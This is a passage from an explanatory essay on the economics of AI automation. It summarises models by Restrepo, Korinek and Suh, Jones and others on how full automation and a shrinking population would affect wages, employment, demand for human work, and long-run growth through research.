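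Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and earn what they did before. But in the pre-AI economy of this proof, people work without any machines. In the model of Korinek and Suh, people without machines earn 36 on the scale of the table above, which is also what they earn after full automation. Wages could therefore meet Restrepo's minimum and still fall far below what people earn today using machines that somebody else owns.

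The speed of the change depends on what is scarce. If firms know how to automate a task but lack the computing power, they automate it gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Pay for a skill then drops suddenly when firms automate the last task that needed it.

### Why population stops limiting output

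At present a country with fewer workers produces less, because some tasks need people. With the starting values of Korinek and Suh, losing half the workforce would cut output by about 40% if capital stayed the same. After full automation, output is:

Y = A × (K + L)

Output is now A(K + L), where K is the number of units of capital, L is the number of workers and A is the output of each unit or worker. Losing half the workforce cuts output by 9% when there are 4.6 units of capital for each worker, but by only 0.5% when there are 100. The owners of the machines can use part of the output to build more, which need no extra staff, so the economy can grow while the population shrinks.

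When machines can do every task, the size of the workforce also stops affecting pay, as in Abeliansky and Prettner's model. When machines can do 80% of tasks, a 10% smaller workforce raises the wage by about 18% if capital stays the same.

### How many people would still have jobs?

Employers in a fully automated economy would hire everyone willing to work for no more than a machine costs, and nobody else. Suppose a machine does an hour's work for $12, and 40 out of every 100 adults are willing to work for that. Those 40 would have jobs. If the population doubled and the same share were willing to work for $12, 80 people would have jobs at that wage. Employment would grow with population, even though the economy no longer needed the extra workers. A minimum wage of $15 would remove all the jobs in which people compete with machines.

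Korinek and Suh assume that everybody works whatever the pay, as does Restrepo, so the labour share can fall almost to zero in their models without unemployment. In practice, people with savings or a pension may refuse to work for $12, while people with nothing else to live on, like many workers in poor countries, may accept much less.

Jobs could also survive because customers want a person to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If society reserves enough tasks for people, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

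Suppose output is $100,000 per worker and workers receive 60% of it, or $60,000 each. Machines then raise output to $1 million per worker. If people spend 10% of their income on work that only humans may do, pay rises to $100,000. If they spend 3%, it falls to $30,000. A small preference for human work can therefore support good wages in a very rich economy, but only if people keep that preference when the human version becomes much more expensive.

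Restrepo doubts that it would. A patient may prefer a human doctor, but few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child. This is a good argument about medicine, where people care mainly about the result, but it is weaker for a wedding, a football match or a trial by jury, where people also care a lot about who takes part.

Governments could also reserve work for people by slowing automation. In a simulation by Korinek and Suh, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts holding automation back in year 14 of the 20-year scenario, and wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

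Much then depends on who owns the machines. If most people own some, they can live partly on the income from them, and falling employment may just mean they have chosen to work less. If a few people own nearly all of them, everyone else has to accept whatever pay is on offer. Demand for human work would probably be lower too, because one very rich household buys fewer haircuts than a thousand ordinary ones with the same total income. Restrepo suggests sharing the gains through a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the income from it.

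### Who will have the ideas?

A shrinking population could hold back wages even without automation, because new ideas come from people. One person's discovery can benefit everybody, so in many theories of growth, living standards depend on how many ideas a society has found. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) shows that living standards stop rising if the population keeps falling.

Suppose researchers discover 100 ideas this year, and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, along with the population. They discover 99 ideas next year and 98 the year after. Over all future years, they would discover a total of 10,000 ideas. If the world already had 10,000, its knowledge could at most double. With a growing population, there would be no such limit.

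The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Jones calls these two futures the "Empty Planet" and the "Expanding Cosmos". Jones also found that good policy may not be enough to avoid the Empty Planet if it comes too late.

Population growth accounts for only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950, according to slides on Jones (2025), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Most of the rest came from temporary sources, as For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* notes. These include longer schooling and a growing share of workers in research. Neither can rise for ever, so population growth would matter more in future if people alone did research.

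AI that can do research would remove that limit. Restrepo extends the model to science and finds that technology grows at the growth rate of computing power divided by β, which is larger the faster ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows by 10% a year and β is 3, technology grows by 3.3% a year and output by 13.3%, even if the population is falling. The formula implies that workers' pay rises with technology, although their share of income still falls towards zero.

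This requires AI to do every essential part of research, and computing power to keep growing quickly. If one step, such as testing drugs on patients, still needed people, progress would again depend on how many people could do it. Basso and Jimeno let robots do research in one version of their model, but because robots also become harder to make, slower population growth lowers long-run growth by just as much as before.

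### Which numbers have economists measured?

The models disagree mainly about quantities that nobody has measured well.

| What the models need | What is known |
|---|---|
| Number of future workers | Fairly certain for about 20 years, since most of them are already alive |
| Physical capital's share of income | Measured at roughly a third, but it varies |
| How easily ordinary capital replaces workers | Many estimates, mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, with some above 1 |
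| How easily AI replaces workers | Few direct estimates |
| How strongly cheap labour encourages new tasks | Unknown |
| How much harder robots become to make | Inferred from past growth |
| How many tasks will always need people | Assumed |
| Computing needed to replace a worker | Rough brain estimates that differ by a factor of 100 |
| How much people will pay for human work | Unknown |

More data on the past may not settle how easily AI replaces workers, because the answer can change as machines improve. Korinek and Suh hold the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, yet in their model an extra machine becomes a perfect replacement for a worker once machines can do most tasks. An economist who estimated the elasticity between machines and workers a few years earlier would have found that they complemented each other, and could have missed the coming fall in wages.
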